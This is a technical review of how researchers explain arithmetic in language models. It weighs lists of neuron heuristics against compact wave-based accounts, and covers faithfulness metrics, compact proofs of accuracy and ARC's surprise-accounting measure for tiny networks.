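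For arithmetic in Llama 3.1 8B, the best methods in the same results have a circuit-model distance of 0.00, against 0.75 for random circuits, but two features of the measure make this standard easier to meet than it seems. First, small circuits have little effect on the score. Under the benchmark's integration rule, a method whose circuits failed completely at every tested size up to 1%, and worked perfectly from 2% upwards, would still have a distance of only about 0.014. Second, $f$ compares only two candidates, the right answer and the answer to the replacement prompt. If the question is 13 + 25 and the replacement prompt's answer is 63, $f$ depends on the logits of 38 and 63, so a circuit that outputs 48 could have a perfect score. The measure of Nikankin and colleagues, despite its faults, registers that error because it compares the right answer with whichever token has the highest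 logit. The benchmark also scores only the choice of which connections to keep, so even with a true zero we still wouldn't have a description of what any of them do.

A high score may also not carry over to slightly different inputs. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports that scores varied across versions of the sentence task in GPT-2, for circuits that keep 5% of the connections. One circuit, found using sentences with two people, had a faithfulness of 0.07 on such sentences, 0.29 on a variant with letters and −0.62 on a variant with three people. All three scores are poor, so they are weak evidence about good circuits, but they do show that the score depends on the inputs as well as the circuit.

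### Averages and rare inputs

Carrying in addition shows what an average can hide. Two random digits sum to 10 or more, and so produce a carry, with probability 0.45 (45 of the 100 possible pairs). They sum to exactly 9 with probability 0.1 (10 pairs), and a column with that sum produces a carry only if it receives one.

Suppose a network adds perfectly, but in an account of how it works, a column passes on a carry only if its own two digits sum to 10 or more. On 258 + 146, the network outputs 404, but the account predicts 304. The carry from the ones raises the tens from 9 to 10, and the account omits the resulting carry to the hundreds. This error occurs in the first two columns when the ones sum to at least 10 and the tens to exactly 9, which has probability 0.45 × 0.1 = 4.5% for random digits. An improved account that follows a carry through one such column, but not through two in a row,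 fails on sums like 2,758 + 1,246, where it predicts 3,004 instead of 4,004. This error also requires the hundreds to sum to 9, so its probability is 0.45%.

The two accounts would therefore score 95.5% and 99.55% on those columns, though neither contains the general rule for carrying. Each account is wrong every time the chain it omits occurs, so someone who knew about the omission could produce as many failures as they liked.

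Whether 4.5% is a small error also depends on the input domain. The cruder account is wrong on 4.5% of additions of random two-digit numbers. The same account is wrong on about 49% of additions of 15-digit numbers, because they have many more places for a carry to pass through a 9.

Small test sets can easily miss rare cases. Nikankin and colleagues evaluated their circuit on 100 prompts per operator. A random sample of 100 has a 64% chance of missing a type of input that occurs 0.45% of the time, and it would take about 660 prompts to have a 95% chance of including at least one. Palumbo and colleagues could make a much stronger claim about their network's first layer. They found no mismatch in about 80,000 formulas, which puts the error rate below roughly 1 in 27,000 with 95% confidence. But that bound applies to random formulas, and the error rate could be much higher on a type of formula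 that the random generator almost never produces.

One remedy, which Miller and colleagues recommend, is to report the worst case along with the average. Researchers can group inputs by the steps they require, such as the length of the longest chain of carries, and give a score for each group. But they need some understanding of the mechanism to know which groups to separate. It is easy to guess that chains of carries matter for column addition, but the hard inputs for a bag of heuristics may be those on which several neurons fail to respond at once, and researchers can't identify those from knowledge of arithmetic alone.

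Therefore, probably no threshold, whether 90%, 96% or 99%, could mark an explanation as complete in general. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026) describes the field's standards as still evolving. An agreed threshold might be useful for comparing methods, but it can't establish that the missing part is unimportant. The crude account of carrying is good enough for estimating how often the network gets two-digit sums right, but useless to someone who has to rely on the network for long columns of figures or wants to find out why it fails on 258 + 146.

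Whatever its use, an explanation must predict more of the network's answers than ordinary arithmetic does. Arithmetic alone predicts 95% of Llama 3 8B's answers, so an account that also predicts 95% has not yet shown any knowledge of the network. It could start to do so by predicting the other 5%, which the model gets wrong.

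## Is a list of heuristics an explanation, or must it be compressed?

Suppose a researcher replaced all 3,200 subtraction neurons in Llama 3 8B with the rules that describe them, and the model still gave the same answers, including the wrong ones. Each rule would consist of a condition and two average activations, and a computer could use the 3,200 rules to predict the model's answer to "226 - 68 =". Some people would call that a complete explanation, while others would call it a copy of the network in different notation and ask for something short enough to show why the rules together produce correct answers.

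### The case for the list

*The Heuristics Hypothesis*, a 2024 post on the forum LessWrong, makes the case for the list most directly. It uses "heuristic" more broadly than the arithmetic study does, to mean any local, simple and interpretable function that a network learns from its training data. These include logical operations and lookups, such as the one from "location of the Eiffel Tower" to "Paris". On this view, each layer of a network has many heuristics, later layers build on the outputs of earlier ones, and researchers should study heuristics before the concepts a network represents.

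The post sets four criteria for an explanation, none of which requires it to be short. Three of them (faithfulness, completeness and minimality) come mostly from Wang and colleagues' work on GPT-2 small. The fourth is comprehensibility, which means that people should be able to understand each heuristic and how all of them work together, probably with help from AI. There doesn't have to be a single correct explanation either. A heuristic that takes "red triangle" as its input is as good as one that takes "red" and "triangle" separately, as long as people can follow it.

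Success then comes in three degrees.

| Degree | What researchers can do | What it would mean for arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | Break one run of the model into heuristics and reproduce its output from them alone | Knowing the votes behind 158 on "226 - 68 =" |
| Medium | Give the heuristics that handle a whole class of inputs | Knowing the rules for all subtractions with operands up to 300 |
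| Strong | Give every heuristic in the model and how they combine | Knowing everything Llama 3 8B does |

The post gives a rough guess that a single run might involve between 1,000 and 1,000,000 heuristics. On the post's scale of success, Nikankin and colleagues are aiming for medium success and are partway there. They have labels for most of the neurons but haven't reproduced the model's answers from those labels. The post acknowledges that weak success is a modest goal in one respect, because a list of heuristics for one input needn't reveal anything about other inputs, just as one entry in a stored table doesn't reveal the others.

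The post also concedes that an unlimited bag of heuristics can fit any behaviour. For example, subtraction could be described with one rule for each pair of operands, such as "if the operands are 226 and 68, answer 158". Each rule would be simple and necessary for exactly one problem, and together they would always be right, but they would just be a stored table of answers. The post replies that its real claim, which evidence could refute, is that people will be able to understand the heuristics. But anyone can understand every entry in a table, so this reply works only if understanding "how all of them work together" requires more than reading them one at a time.

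A better defence ties the rules to the network's own parts. Llama 3 8B computes the 90,601 additions with operands up to 300 using about 3,200 neurons in its later layers, or one neuron for every 28 problems. An account that has to match those neurons can't use a separate rule for each problem. Because the network already compresses the problems to some extent, a neuron-by-neuron list does too.

This defence assumes that the network really contains the rules. The post warns that researchers find simple heuristics more easily than complicated structures, so evidence for heuristics would accumulate whether or not the network contained them. The warning applies fairly strongly to arithmetic, where people picked the types of rule by eye.

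### A list that turned out to be an integral

A much smaller network provides the best example of what a list can miss. *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) studied one-layer transformers with 512 neurons that add numbers on a clock with 59 hours. The networks get all 3,481 possible problems right. Earlier researchers had worked out most of the method and named it the "pizza" algorithm. The network places $a$ and $b$ on a circle at angles $\omega a$ and $\omega b$, where $\omega$ is the angle between neighbouring numbers, and averages the two points. The average lies halfway between them, at the angle $\omega(a+b)/2$. The MLP has to double this angle to get $\omega(a+b)$, and the network can then score the candidates much as in the clock method.

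The earlier researchers ran the MLP on every possible input and inspected the outputs. This confirmed that the neurons double an angle, but nobody had explained how they do it. Yip and colleagues object that this amounts to a "null interpretation", because it describes the MLP only by listing its inputs and outputs. The list is accurate, but it doesn't explain how the MLP works inside.

In their own account, they start by observing that each neuron follows mostly one wave. For most neurons in the network they examined most closely, a single frequency accounts for over 96% of the variation in the neuron's input and over 98% of the variation in its output weights. The network uses four frequencies, so the neurons fall into four groups.

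Neurons within a group differ mainly in their phase $\phi$, which determines where on the circle each neuron is most active. Apart from scaling, a neuron's activation is $\text{ReLU}[\cos(\omega(a+b)/2+\phi)]$, where ReLU changes only negative numbers, setting them to zero. Its contribution to the score for a candidate $c$ is this activation multiplied by $\cos(\omega c+2\phi)$. So the output phase is twice the input phase, and the measured phases follow this rule almost exactly.

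On its own, each of these neurons looks like a rather poor heuristic. For example, the neuron with $\phi=0$ always favours candidates near 0. If the halved angle is 60°, the right answer lies at 120°. The neuron is active at half strength, and because the cosine of 120° is negative, it lowers the score of the right answer. A researcher could write 512 entries of this kind, each listing a condition, the answers the neuron favours and the many cases where it is wrong.

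The entries make sense only as a group. On the same problem, the neuron with $\phi=-60°$ is active at full strength and gives the right answer the largest vote it can. Since the phases are spread around the whole circle, adding up the votes is a way of estimating the area under a curve with rectangles. Each neuron supplies one rectangle: its weights set the width, and the curve's value at its phase sets the height. The exact area is

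$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi}\text{ReLU}\left[\cos\left(\tfrac{\omega(a+b)}{2}+\phi\right)\right]\cos(\omega c+2\phi)\,d\phi=\tfrac{2}{3}\cos(\omega(a+b-c))$$

and the right-hand side is largest when $c$ is the correct answer. Four frequencies, the doubling rule and the spread of the phases replace 512 separate entries, and they also explain why the misfires cancel.

Yip and colleagues tested this description on every input and found that the sum over the real neurons differed from the exact area by 3% to 5%, depending on the frequency. They also used the weights to derive guaranteed upper bounds on the error without running the network on every input. For the main nonlinear part of the computation, these bounds ranged from 48% to 70%. Any bound below 100% shows that the description contains real information about the network, but the large difference between the bounds and the measured error shows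 that it is still incomplete. They attribute this to not knowing how to account for how gaps and overlaps between rectangles cancel out.

The short description also made it possible to find an error in it. In the pizza algorithm, the average of two points on opposite sides of the circle lies near the centre, so the scores should be weak for such pairs. A formula with this weakness accounted for 86% of the variation in the network's scores, but the plain clock formula, which lacks it, accounted for 98%. Yip and colleagues investigated the mismatch and found that most neurons carry a fainter second wave at twice the frequency, which strengthens the right answer where the main wave fades. The formula's failed prediction led them to this second wave, which in a list would have been a small irregularity in each of several hundred entries.

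However, the description doesn't fit every network. Of 151 networks trained from different random starting points, 100 had matching input and output frequencies in every neuron. Among those 100, the doubling rule held closely at all frequencies in 78, and the phases passed a test for even spacing in 54. This test is lenient because it requires only that the gaps between phases vary by less than their average size, and the gaps between randomly scattered phases would vary by about that much. Even for a tiny network on a task with an exact solution, someone has to check that the short description applies.

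### Compact accounts of addition in language models

Several groups have proposed compact accounts of ordinary addition in large models. In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-2 XL extra training on sums of two numbers up to 260, after which it got 99.7% of test problems right. They then broke each component's contribution to the logits into a sum of waves along the number line. A slow wave raises the logits of a broad range of numbers around the answer. A wave of period 2 raises the logits of every number with the right parity, and a wave of period 10 does the same for every number with the right last digit. For "Put together 15 and 93", the five largest waves are enough to give 108 the highest logit.

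To test this, Zhou and colleagues filtered out either the slow waves or the fast ones (period of about 10 or less) and measured accuracy.

| Waves removed | From attention only | From MLPs only | From both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 99.1% | 35.9% | 5.9% |
| Fast | 78.4% | 98.1% | 27.1% |

Without slow waves in the MLPs, the model's answers were off by 10, 50 or 100 but kept the right last digit. Without fast waves in attention, they were off by less than 6. So the slow waves determine the rough size of the answer, mainly through the MLPs, and the fast waves determine the last digit, mainly through attention. This model had special training on addition, but Zhou and colleagues found similar waves in GPT-J when they gave it four worked examples, and 93% of GPT-J's errors were multiples of 10.

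In 2025, researchers at Anthropic described a similar division in their model Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the model adds 36 and 59, one path estimates the sum, while a parallel path uses the last digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the sum ends in 5. Kantamneni and Tegmark's helix similarly has a straight-line coordinate for size and circles for the digits.

All of these accounts combine a rough size with exact remainders. The bag of heuristics does too, through its range rules and its rules for remainders and digits. Reviewers of the field disagree on how to classify these accounts. *Addition in Four Movements* counts the work of Zhou and colleagues as evidence for heuristics and the helix as evidence for an algorithm, although both rely on waves with periods of 2, 5 and 10.

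The helix account is also less compact than it first seems. To describe individual neurons in GPT-J, Kantamneni and Tegmark took the 1% that matter most for addition, 4,587 in all, and fitted each one's input with the same formula, which combines linear terms and waves of periods 2, 5, 10 and 100 in $a$, $b$ and $a+b$. They then replaced the real values with the formula's values, with all other neurons mean-ablated, and kept about 75% of the performance they got with the real values. The heuristic account still lacks a replacement test like this on neurons. But the formula has 27 adjustable numbers per neuron, nearly 124,000 in total, so this description is also a list, although every entry has the same form.

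Kantamneni and Tegmark's account is also missing a central step. They show that the model has helices for $a$ and $b$ and later has one for $a+b$, but they could not find out how the MLPs produce the helix for $a+b$ from the other two. They suspect the MLPs use a trigonometric identity but could not isolate it.

### Rivals, or the same neurons at another level?

The list of heuristics and the wave description can both be right only if they agree about what each neuron does, and in principle they make different predictions. If a neuron labeled "the result ends in 8" literally follows that rule, it responds no more to a result ending in 7 than to one ending in 3, but if it follows a wave of period 10 that peaks at 8, it responds much more to the result ending in 7.

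| Last digit of the result | 8 | 7 or 9 | 6 or 0 | 5 or 1 | 4 or 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict rule | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wave of period 10 | 1 | 0.81 | 0.31 | −0.31 | −0.81 | −1 |

Nikankin and colleagues' matching procedure would give both rows a perfect score, so a researcher would have to compare the average activation for each last digit instead.

Real neurons may well fall between the two rows, and the wave account can fit those too, just as an unlimited bag of heuristics can. Waves with periods 10, 5, 3⅓, 2.5 and 2, plus a constant, can exactly reproduce any pattern over the ten digits, including the strict rule. So the claim that a neuron "uses waves" has content only if it limits which waves are allowed.

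Of the 2026 studies, *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues) comes closest to deciding the matter. The researchers asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "what month is six months after August?" The model adds 6 and 8 to get 14 and then converts 14 into February, rather than moving six steps around the circle in which it represents the months. When the researchers copied the relevant internal values from "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February".

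Much of the addition happens in layer 18, where 28 neurons account for most of the MLP's contribution. Setting them to zero cut accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%, while setting all the other MLP neurons in that layer to zero left it at 86%. The 28 neurons form separate clusters with periods 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, and the outputs of each cluster add up to a vector that points to the sum's position on a circle with that period.

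These results favour a compact account in two ways. First, the model uses the same small set of neurons for months, weekdays, hours and plain addition, since all but one of the neurons the researchers identified for the calendar and clock questions are among the 28. Someone who compiled heuristics task by task would have had four lists and might never have compared them. Second, a compact account helps show where errors occur. When the researchers copied the internal values from month questions the model got wrong into an addition prompt, the model produced the correct sum 63% of the time. In those cases, it had added correctly but failed to turn the number into a month.

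Still, some of the 28 neurons are easy to read as heuristics. Two have period 2, and a wave with period 2 is equivalent to a parity rule. One of them responds when an even and an odd number are added, and the other responds to two even numbers. Removing both shifts probability from the right answer to neighbouring numbers of the wrong parity.

Feucht and colleagues didn't compare the two descriptions on the same neurons, or replace the neurons with the values that either description predicts. Their interventions on the waves also needed ten times the natural strength to work well, which they take to mean that the waves alone may not fully override what later layers do. The dispute therefore remains open, though for addition it increasingly looks as though both descriptions apply to the same neurons and the waves better explain how neurons in the same cluster combine.

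### Families of rules

A middle position is that thousands of heuristics can come from a few families, each with adjustable parameters. Naganna and colleagues use the same five families as the original study. A range rule, for example, is defined by only a quantity (an operand or the result) and two endpoints. Since there are 45,451 possible ranges between 0 and 300, this one template can generate far more rules than the model has neurons for arithmetic.

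Templates shorten each entry but don't reduce the number of entries, because we still have to record which rules the network contains. A template can also be an imperfect description of what a neuron does. For example, neuron 3168 in layer 30 of Llama 3 8B belongs to two families, as a rule for results with the digits 005 and as a rule for results from 4 to 6. Both labels fit the three tokens it promotes most, "5", "005" and "05", but neither accounts for the next two, 948 and 891.

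In modular addition, turning a list of neurons into a short explanation takes regularities across neurons as well as a template for each one. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, trained a simpler network with 512 neurons to add modulo 23. Each neuron has 23 input weights and 23 output weights. Both sets follow a cosine of the same frequency, and the output phase is again twice the input phase, so a template with a frequency, a phase and two magnitudes describes all 46 weights. Across neurons, the magnitudes are nearly equal and the phases are spread symmetrically around the circle. He and colleagues describe the result as a majority vote in which single neurons are noisy and biased and the symmetry cancels the noise.

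So this network combines many unreliable heuristics, but it also has a short explanation because its parameters follow a pattern. From the template alone, the only way to tell that the right answer gets the highest total is to add up the heuristics' contributions for each problem separately. The symmetry of the phases explains why this happens for every problem.

Researchers have loosely fitting templates for arithmetic heuristics. They also have a link between what activates a neuron and which results it promotes, since a direct heuristic by definition promotes the results that match its condition. Nikankin and colleagues don't report any pattern in the templates' parameters. If the range rules overlapped evenly from 0 to 300 and the last-digit rules covered all ten digits equally often, researchers could calculate the lead that the right answer should have on a typical problem, and look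 for mistakes wherever coverage is thin. If the coverage is irregular, the heuristics have to be listed individually. Counting how many rules cover each possible result would be a fairly easy way to start checking which is the case.

### When a board can stand in for the rules beneath it

A similar question came up with a network trained on the board game Othello, in which placing a disc can flip the opponent's discs. In 2022, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a transformer, OthelloGPT, to predict legal moves from written records of games, without showing it a board or the rules. They could read the state of the board from the model's internal vectors, and changing the board represented there changed the moves it predicted. These results suggested a short explanation, that the model keeps track of the board and picks moves that are legal on it. In 2024, other researchers studied how the model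 works out the board and reported finding many narrow rules, each covering a small part of the board.

*The Heuristics Hypothesis* argues against saying only that OthelloGPT has learned the board and ignoring the heuristics underneath. The larger models people care about probably have imperfect pictures of the world, and researchers will need the heuristics to find out where those pictures are wrong. The paper accepts a summary in place of a set of heuristics when errors in that part of the model wouldn't matter for safety.

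It seems more useful to ask which part of the computation the summary replaces. Suppose the narrow rules misfire and the model represents a black disc as white. The board-level description can still correctly describe what happens next, because the model may go on to predict moves that would be legal on the board it represents. But we couldn't use that description to predict that the model would get this square wrong. The board can therefore replace the rules in an explanation of what the model does with the board, but not of how the model arrives at it.

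Whether a summary of the model's addition is useful depends on the question. "The model computes 14 and converts it to February" helps someone investigating why month questions fail after a correct addition, but not someone who wants to know which additions the 28 neurons get wrong.

### Does more detail make an explanation better?

Philosophers of science have had a version of this dispute about mechanisms in general. Critics accused proponents of mechanistic explanation of believing that more detail always improves a model of a mechanism, which would make every useful simplification a defect. Carl Craver and David Kaplan replied in *Are More Details Better?* (2020) that only relevant details count, and that which details are relevant depends on whether we are explaining why something happened rather than one specific alternative or another.

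The toy bag for 226 − 68 has rules for range, last digit and remainder. The remainder rule alone explains why the answer is 158 rather than 168, since both numbers are in the range and end in 8. If the question is why the answer is 158 rather than 128, only the range rule matters, because those two numbers have the same last digit and remainder. In either case, adding the other two rules makes the explanation longer without making it better. However, an explanation of subtraction has to cover every such contrast on every problem, and it isn't obvious that any of the 3,200 neurons would then be irrelevant.

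Timothy Lillicrap and Konrad Kording are more pessimistic about trained networks in *What Does It Mean to Understand a Neural Network?* (2019). A network for recognising objects has millions of weights that have absorbed a lot of detail about what the world looks like, and there may be no compact description of what they do. But how the network came about can be described briefly, because its architecture, training goal and learning rule fit into a small computer program. Lillicrap and Kording suggest looking for understanding there.

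For arithmetic, this argument is weaker when applied to the task and stronger when applied to the model's errors. Addition has a very short description, so if the account of a network that adds is long, the length comes from the network and not from the task. But the errors Llama 3 8B makes on roughly 5% of problems may depend on accidents of training, and there is no reason to expect them to be compressible. A training recipe may explain why a network ends up with heuristics, but nobody can use it to predict an answer without repeating the training. At its best, it explains why the parts have the form they do. For example, He and colleagues show that frequencies compete within each neuron during training, and that a frequency wins if it starts out large and its input and output phases are already close to the doubling rule.

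Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, favor compression but don't consider brevity enough. They note that a zip file is shorter than the original but no easier to understand, so an explanation has to compress in a way that helps a person grasp, reproduce or predict what happens. They also require each intermediate step of the explanation to match the corresponding activations in the network. This rules out replacing Llama's neurons with the schoolbook method just because it is shorter and usually gives the same answer. In related work on explanatory virtues, they call for a clearer definition of simplicity and for explanations that unify separate findings, as the shared 28 neurons do for months and sums.

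Bags of heuristics are hard to fit into this view. Ayonrinde and Jaburi want to explain how networks generalise, meaning how they use regularities in their training data to handle new inputs. They allow that a model may sometimes have memorised answers or be using "bags of faulty heuristics", and that an account of its internals then need not be an interesting explanation of generalisation. But Llama 3 8B generalises to some extent, because each rule covers many problems, and it also makes mistakes, so an account that kept only the elegant part would be missing those mistakes.

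Ayonrinde and Jaburi also argue that the right level of detail depends on what people want to do with an explanation. Crude steering of a model may need only a rough account, while a guarantee about its behaviour needs a very precise one. This explains much of the disagreement over lists. Someone choosing which neurons to edit to change the answer to 226 − 68 needs the entries, and the integral would be of little help. But the entries, however many there are, don't explain why the votes favour the right answer, and someone deciding whether to trust the model on problems that nobody has tried needs that explanation.

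A complete explanation should serve both people, so a bare list is not enough without evidence that its entries have no further pattern. That evidence is hard to get. Researchers had every weight of the modular-addition networks and could run them on every input, yet they treated the MLP as a black box for more than a year before anyone recognised the integral. Llama 3 8B has about 450,000 neurons, so if nobody has found a shorter description of how it subtracts, that is only weak evidence that none exists.

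## How can the gain from compression be measured?

Describing a pattern in a list of 3,200 rules may take more space than the pattern saves, so a measure of the gain from compression has to count both the space saved and the space used. Researchers have proposed two such measures. One is the length of a mathematical proof that the network performs well, and the other is the number of bits needed to specify the explanation and whatever it leaves unexplained.

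### Proving that a network is accurate

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained 151 small transformers to pick the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. Each network has one layer with a single attention head and no MLP, and on average the networks get 99.92% of sequences right. The head gives a number about 3.4 times as much attention as the number just below it, so most of its attention goes to the largest one, and it copies what it attends to into the output.

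The researchers then proved lower bounds on each network's accuracy. Such a proof consists of a calculation that turns the network's weights into a number, and an argument that, whatever the weights are, this number is at most the true accuracy. The argument is short, so the length of the proof is roughly the number of arithmetic operations in the calculation.

The longest proof consists of running the network on all 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) sequences. It gives the exact accuracy and requires no understanding of the network. The shortest proof shows only that the accuracy is at least 0%, which is true of any network. Gross and colleagues wrote 102 proof strategies, most of which lie between these extremes. The table shows five of them, averaged over the 151 networks.

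| Proof strategy | Operations | Proven accuracy | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% | 2³⁰ |
| Cubic | 2²⁵ | 95.3% | 2¹⁴ |
| Sub-cubic | 2²¹ | 70.2% | 2¹³ |
| Sub-cubic, attention reduced to its main pattern | 2²² | 67.5% | 2¹² |
| Sub-cubic, without the averaging trick described below | 2²¹ | 34.9% | 2¹³ |

The cubic proof, whose computation grows with the cube of the number of tokens, splits the network into the path that sets the attention, the path that copies, and a direct path from the last number to the output. Gross and colleagues showed that a network of this type gets a sequence right whenever it gets a set of simpler sequences right, each with at most three different numbers. Checking only the simpler sequences reduces the computation by a factor of about four million. But the proof counts a sequence as a failure if the network gets any of the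 corresponding simpler sequences wrong, even when it gets the sequence itself right, so the proven accuracy drops to 95.3%. The sub-cubic proofs use more of the mechanism. Since attention depends mainly on the size of a number, they put all the numbers well below the largest into one group and assume the worst case within that group.

The last column, unexplained dimensionality, is the researchers' measure of how much understanding a proof uses. It is the number of free parameters still needed to describe the network's behaviour if the structure that the proof relies on is really there. Brute force relies on no structure, so it needs a score for each of 64 answers on each of 2²⁴ sequences, or 2³⁰ scores in total. Shorter proofs tend to leave fewer dimensions unexplained, which supports the idea that compression and understanding go together.

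However, each network has only 8,320 weights. Even the best proof in the table leaves 2¹² dimensions unexplained, about half that number, so much of the network remains uncompressed. Gross and colleagues report that they could not shorten the part of the proof about copying, and that the proofs gave them no qualitatively new insight into the network.

### Why short proofs give weak bounds

Suppose one part of a network adds $y$ points to the right answer's lead and another subtracts $y$ points, where $y$ depends on the input and lies between 0 and 10. The two parts always cancel. Bounding each part separately means using its worst case, which is 0 points for the first and −10 for the second, so this proves only that their total is at least −10. A better bound requires knowing that both parts depend on the same $y$.

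The averaging trick in the table uses this kind of knowledge. If a component varies a lot with one number and hardly at all with another, the proof can move the component's average into the calculation that already tracks the first number, and take the worst case only over the small remainder. This raised the proven accuracy from 34.9% to 70.2% with about the same amount of computation.

The trick works only for errors with a known pattern, and some errors don't have one. The matrix that determines attention in these networks is a product of smaller matrices. Its main component is about 620 times as large as the next, so keeping only that component describes the matrix nearly exactly. But when Gross and colleagues simplified the smaller matrices one at a time and combined the worst-case errors, the bound on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, which made the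 proof useless. They suspect that there is often no short, readable explanation for why such errors don't build up.

Worst-case error bounds are a serious problem for a bag of heuristics. Suppose that each of 3,200 rules misstates its neuron's vote by 0.01 points, in either direction. In the worst case these errors add up to 32 points, which would probably be enough to erase any lead. If they are independent, the typical total is only 0.01 × √3,200, or about 0.6 points. A bag works because these errors cancel, but a proof can't rely on that unless someone first proves that the errors don't mostly go in the same direction. For the same reason, Yip and colleagues' guaranteed error bounds for modular addition were far looser than the errors they measured.

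### Counting surprise in bits

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded the work on compact proofs, doubts that provable guarantees can work for large networks. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* proposes using a best guess instead of a worst-case guarantee. This means treating parts of a network as unrelated until someone points out a relation, then taking it into account. Mathematicians reason this way about the digits of π. Nobody has proved that a tenth of them are zeros, but a tenth is the sensible estimate as long as nobody knows of a pattern. ARC called such a guess a "heuristic explanation" but now prefers "mechanistic estimate". In the older term, "heuristic" describes the reasoning, not rules inside a network.

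To grade an estimate, ARC asks how surprising the network's behaviour still is to someone who has the explanation:

$$\text{total surprise} = \text{surprise of the explanation} + \text{surprise given the explanation}$$

An event with probability $p$ has a surprise of $\log_2(1/p)$ bits, so a fair coin landing heads has a surprise of one bit. The first term measures the surprise of every fact in the explanation that could just as well have been otherwise. The second measures the surprise of the behaviour that the explanation doesn't predict. They correspond to the length of a proof and the looseness of its bound, but we can add them because both are in bits.

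ARC's worked example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight inputs. Its top and bottom halves receive the same inputs, and a final gate combines their outputs. The circuit looks random, but it outputs TRUE on all 256 possible inputs. Without an explanation, each output could be TRUE or FALSE, so the total is 256 bits.

Noticing that the final gate is an OR gives a small improvement. Specifying this takes one bit, because the gate could have been an AND. An OR gate with random inputs gives TRUE three quarters of the time, so each output now takes $\log_2(1/0.75)$ bits, about 0.415, and all the outputs together take 106.25 bits.

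The NOT gates also have a pattern. Every gate input in the top half has a counterpart in the bottom half. In the eight pairs nearest the circuit's inputs, exactly one member has a NOT gate, so the two always take opposite values. In the other seven pairs, either both members have a NOT gate or neither does. If the AND and OR gates had no pattern of their own, the correlation of −1 within the first eight pairs would halve at each layer, leaving a correlation of −0.125 between the two inputs of the final gate. This would raise the chance of TRUE to 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.125 = 0.78125. Stating the pattern takes 15 bits, one per pair.

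Finally, wherever the top half has an AND gate, the bottom half has an OR gate, and vice versa. This takes seven more bits, one per pair of gates. The bottom half is therefore the negation of the top half, and "something or its negation" is always TRUE.

| Explanation | Surprise of the explanation | Surprise given the explanation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The final gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
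| The NOT gates have a pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| The AND and OR gates have a pattern too | 23 | 0 | 23 |

Including the pattern of NOT gates adds 15 bits to the description and removes 15.08, a net reduction of only 0.08 bits, but the final explanation is impossible without it. A researcher who kept only the steps with a clear gain could easily have stopped at 107 bits, with most of the explanation still to find. So a small gain from the latest discovery is weak evidence that little is left to discover.

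ARC therefore has a separate rule for when to stop, which compares the total surprise with the amount of optimisation that produced the behaviour. If the two are equal, there is no reason to expect a better explanation. The circuit's designer chose the top half at random, made the bottom half its negation, and joined them with an OR. A random circuit of the same shape would meet all 23 conditions about once in 2²³ attempts, so the design took 23 bits of selection, the same as the explanation's total surprise.

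The same reasoning gives an answer to the dispute about lists. ARC holds that a lookup table is a good enough explanation of a network that has memorised a set of facts if no other explanation has a lower total. On this view, a list of heuristics is also good enough if it meets the same condition.

### Networks with 10, 32 and 432 parameters

In January 2026, ARC published a collection of tiny trained networks to test whether anyone can explain a network fully. *AlgZoo* treats an explanation as an estimate of how well a network performs, derived from the network's weights rather than from running it on examples. It considers a network fully understood when the estimate's total surprise is no higher than the number of bits of optimisation that went into selecting the network.

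ARC has spent the most time on networks that find the position of the second-largest number in a sequence. These networks are recurrent, which means they read one number at a time and use the same weights at each step to update a few neurons.

The smallest has ten parameters and reads two numbers, so it only has to find the smaller one. It fails about once in 13,000 attempts. The difference between its two output scores has the form $a_0x_0 - a_1x_1$, where $x_0$ and $x_1$ are the inputs and the positive coefficients $a_0$ and $a_1$ change between six regions of the input plane. In four regions, it is enough to know which coefficient is larger. In the other two, the coefficients have to be almost equal, and they match to within about one part in 2¹¹. ARC adds up the cost as follows:

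- 14 bits for the signs of the ten parameters and for whether each of four of them is above or below 1 in size.
- 4 bits for which coefficient is larger in four of the regions.
- 22 bits for the two near-equalities, at 11 bits each.

The total is 40 bits. The remaining mismatch between the coefficients predicts an error rate very close to the measured rate, so almost nothing is left to explain. ARC says only that 40 bits "plausibly" matches the optimisation that went into the network, because training probably had to make those coefficients nearly equal. So even with ten parameters, the claim of full understanding depends on a rough estimate of what training did.

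This analysis checks regions one by one, which would not work for a deeper network because the number of regions grows exponentially with depth. For a 32-parameter network that reads three numbers and is 98.5% accurate, ARC's researchers used approximate symmetries to reduce the number of checks. They think they more or less understand this network, but are less sure.

The next network ARC's researchers studied closely has 432 parameters, takes ten numbers as input and is right 95.3% of the time. They worked out what five of its 16 neurons do. One roughly tracks the largest number so far, not counting the latest. Others compute the largest number with one position left out, which is useful because leaving out the largest number reveals the second-largest. The researchers used this idea to build a network by hand that is right 99% of the time.

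ARC counts the explanation as incomplete, even though the researchers found meaningful features and a working algorithm based on them, which is a success by the usual standards of interpretability. Most of the other 11 neurons have dense connections that nobody has explained. The handmade network has 22 neurons that mostly don't correspond to the trained ones, and the small errors in each description grow as the neurons become more complicated. Nobody could derive an adequate estimate of the 95.3% from the features.

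Surprise is hard to add up for larger networks, so ARC also uses an easier test of whether an estimate from the weights is as accurate as one from random sampling with the same amount of computing. For the ten-parameter network, an estimate that took a handful of operations matched the accuracy of tens of thousands of samples. ARC has challenged others to match sampling on the network with 432 parameters.

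Nobody appears to have met that challenge. One reader, Martin Keane, found that the network becomes 100% accurate when all inputs except the largest two are set to zero, which suggests that its mistakes come from interference from the other eight. Keane also showed that the network reduces to a chain of linear steps once we know which neurons are active at each step. But estimating the accuracy would require deriving those patterns of activity from the weights.

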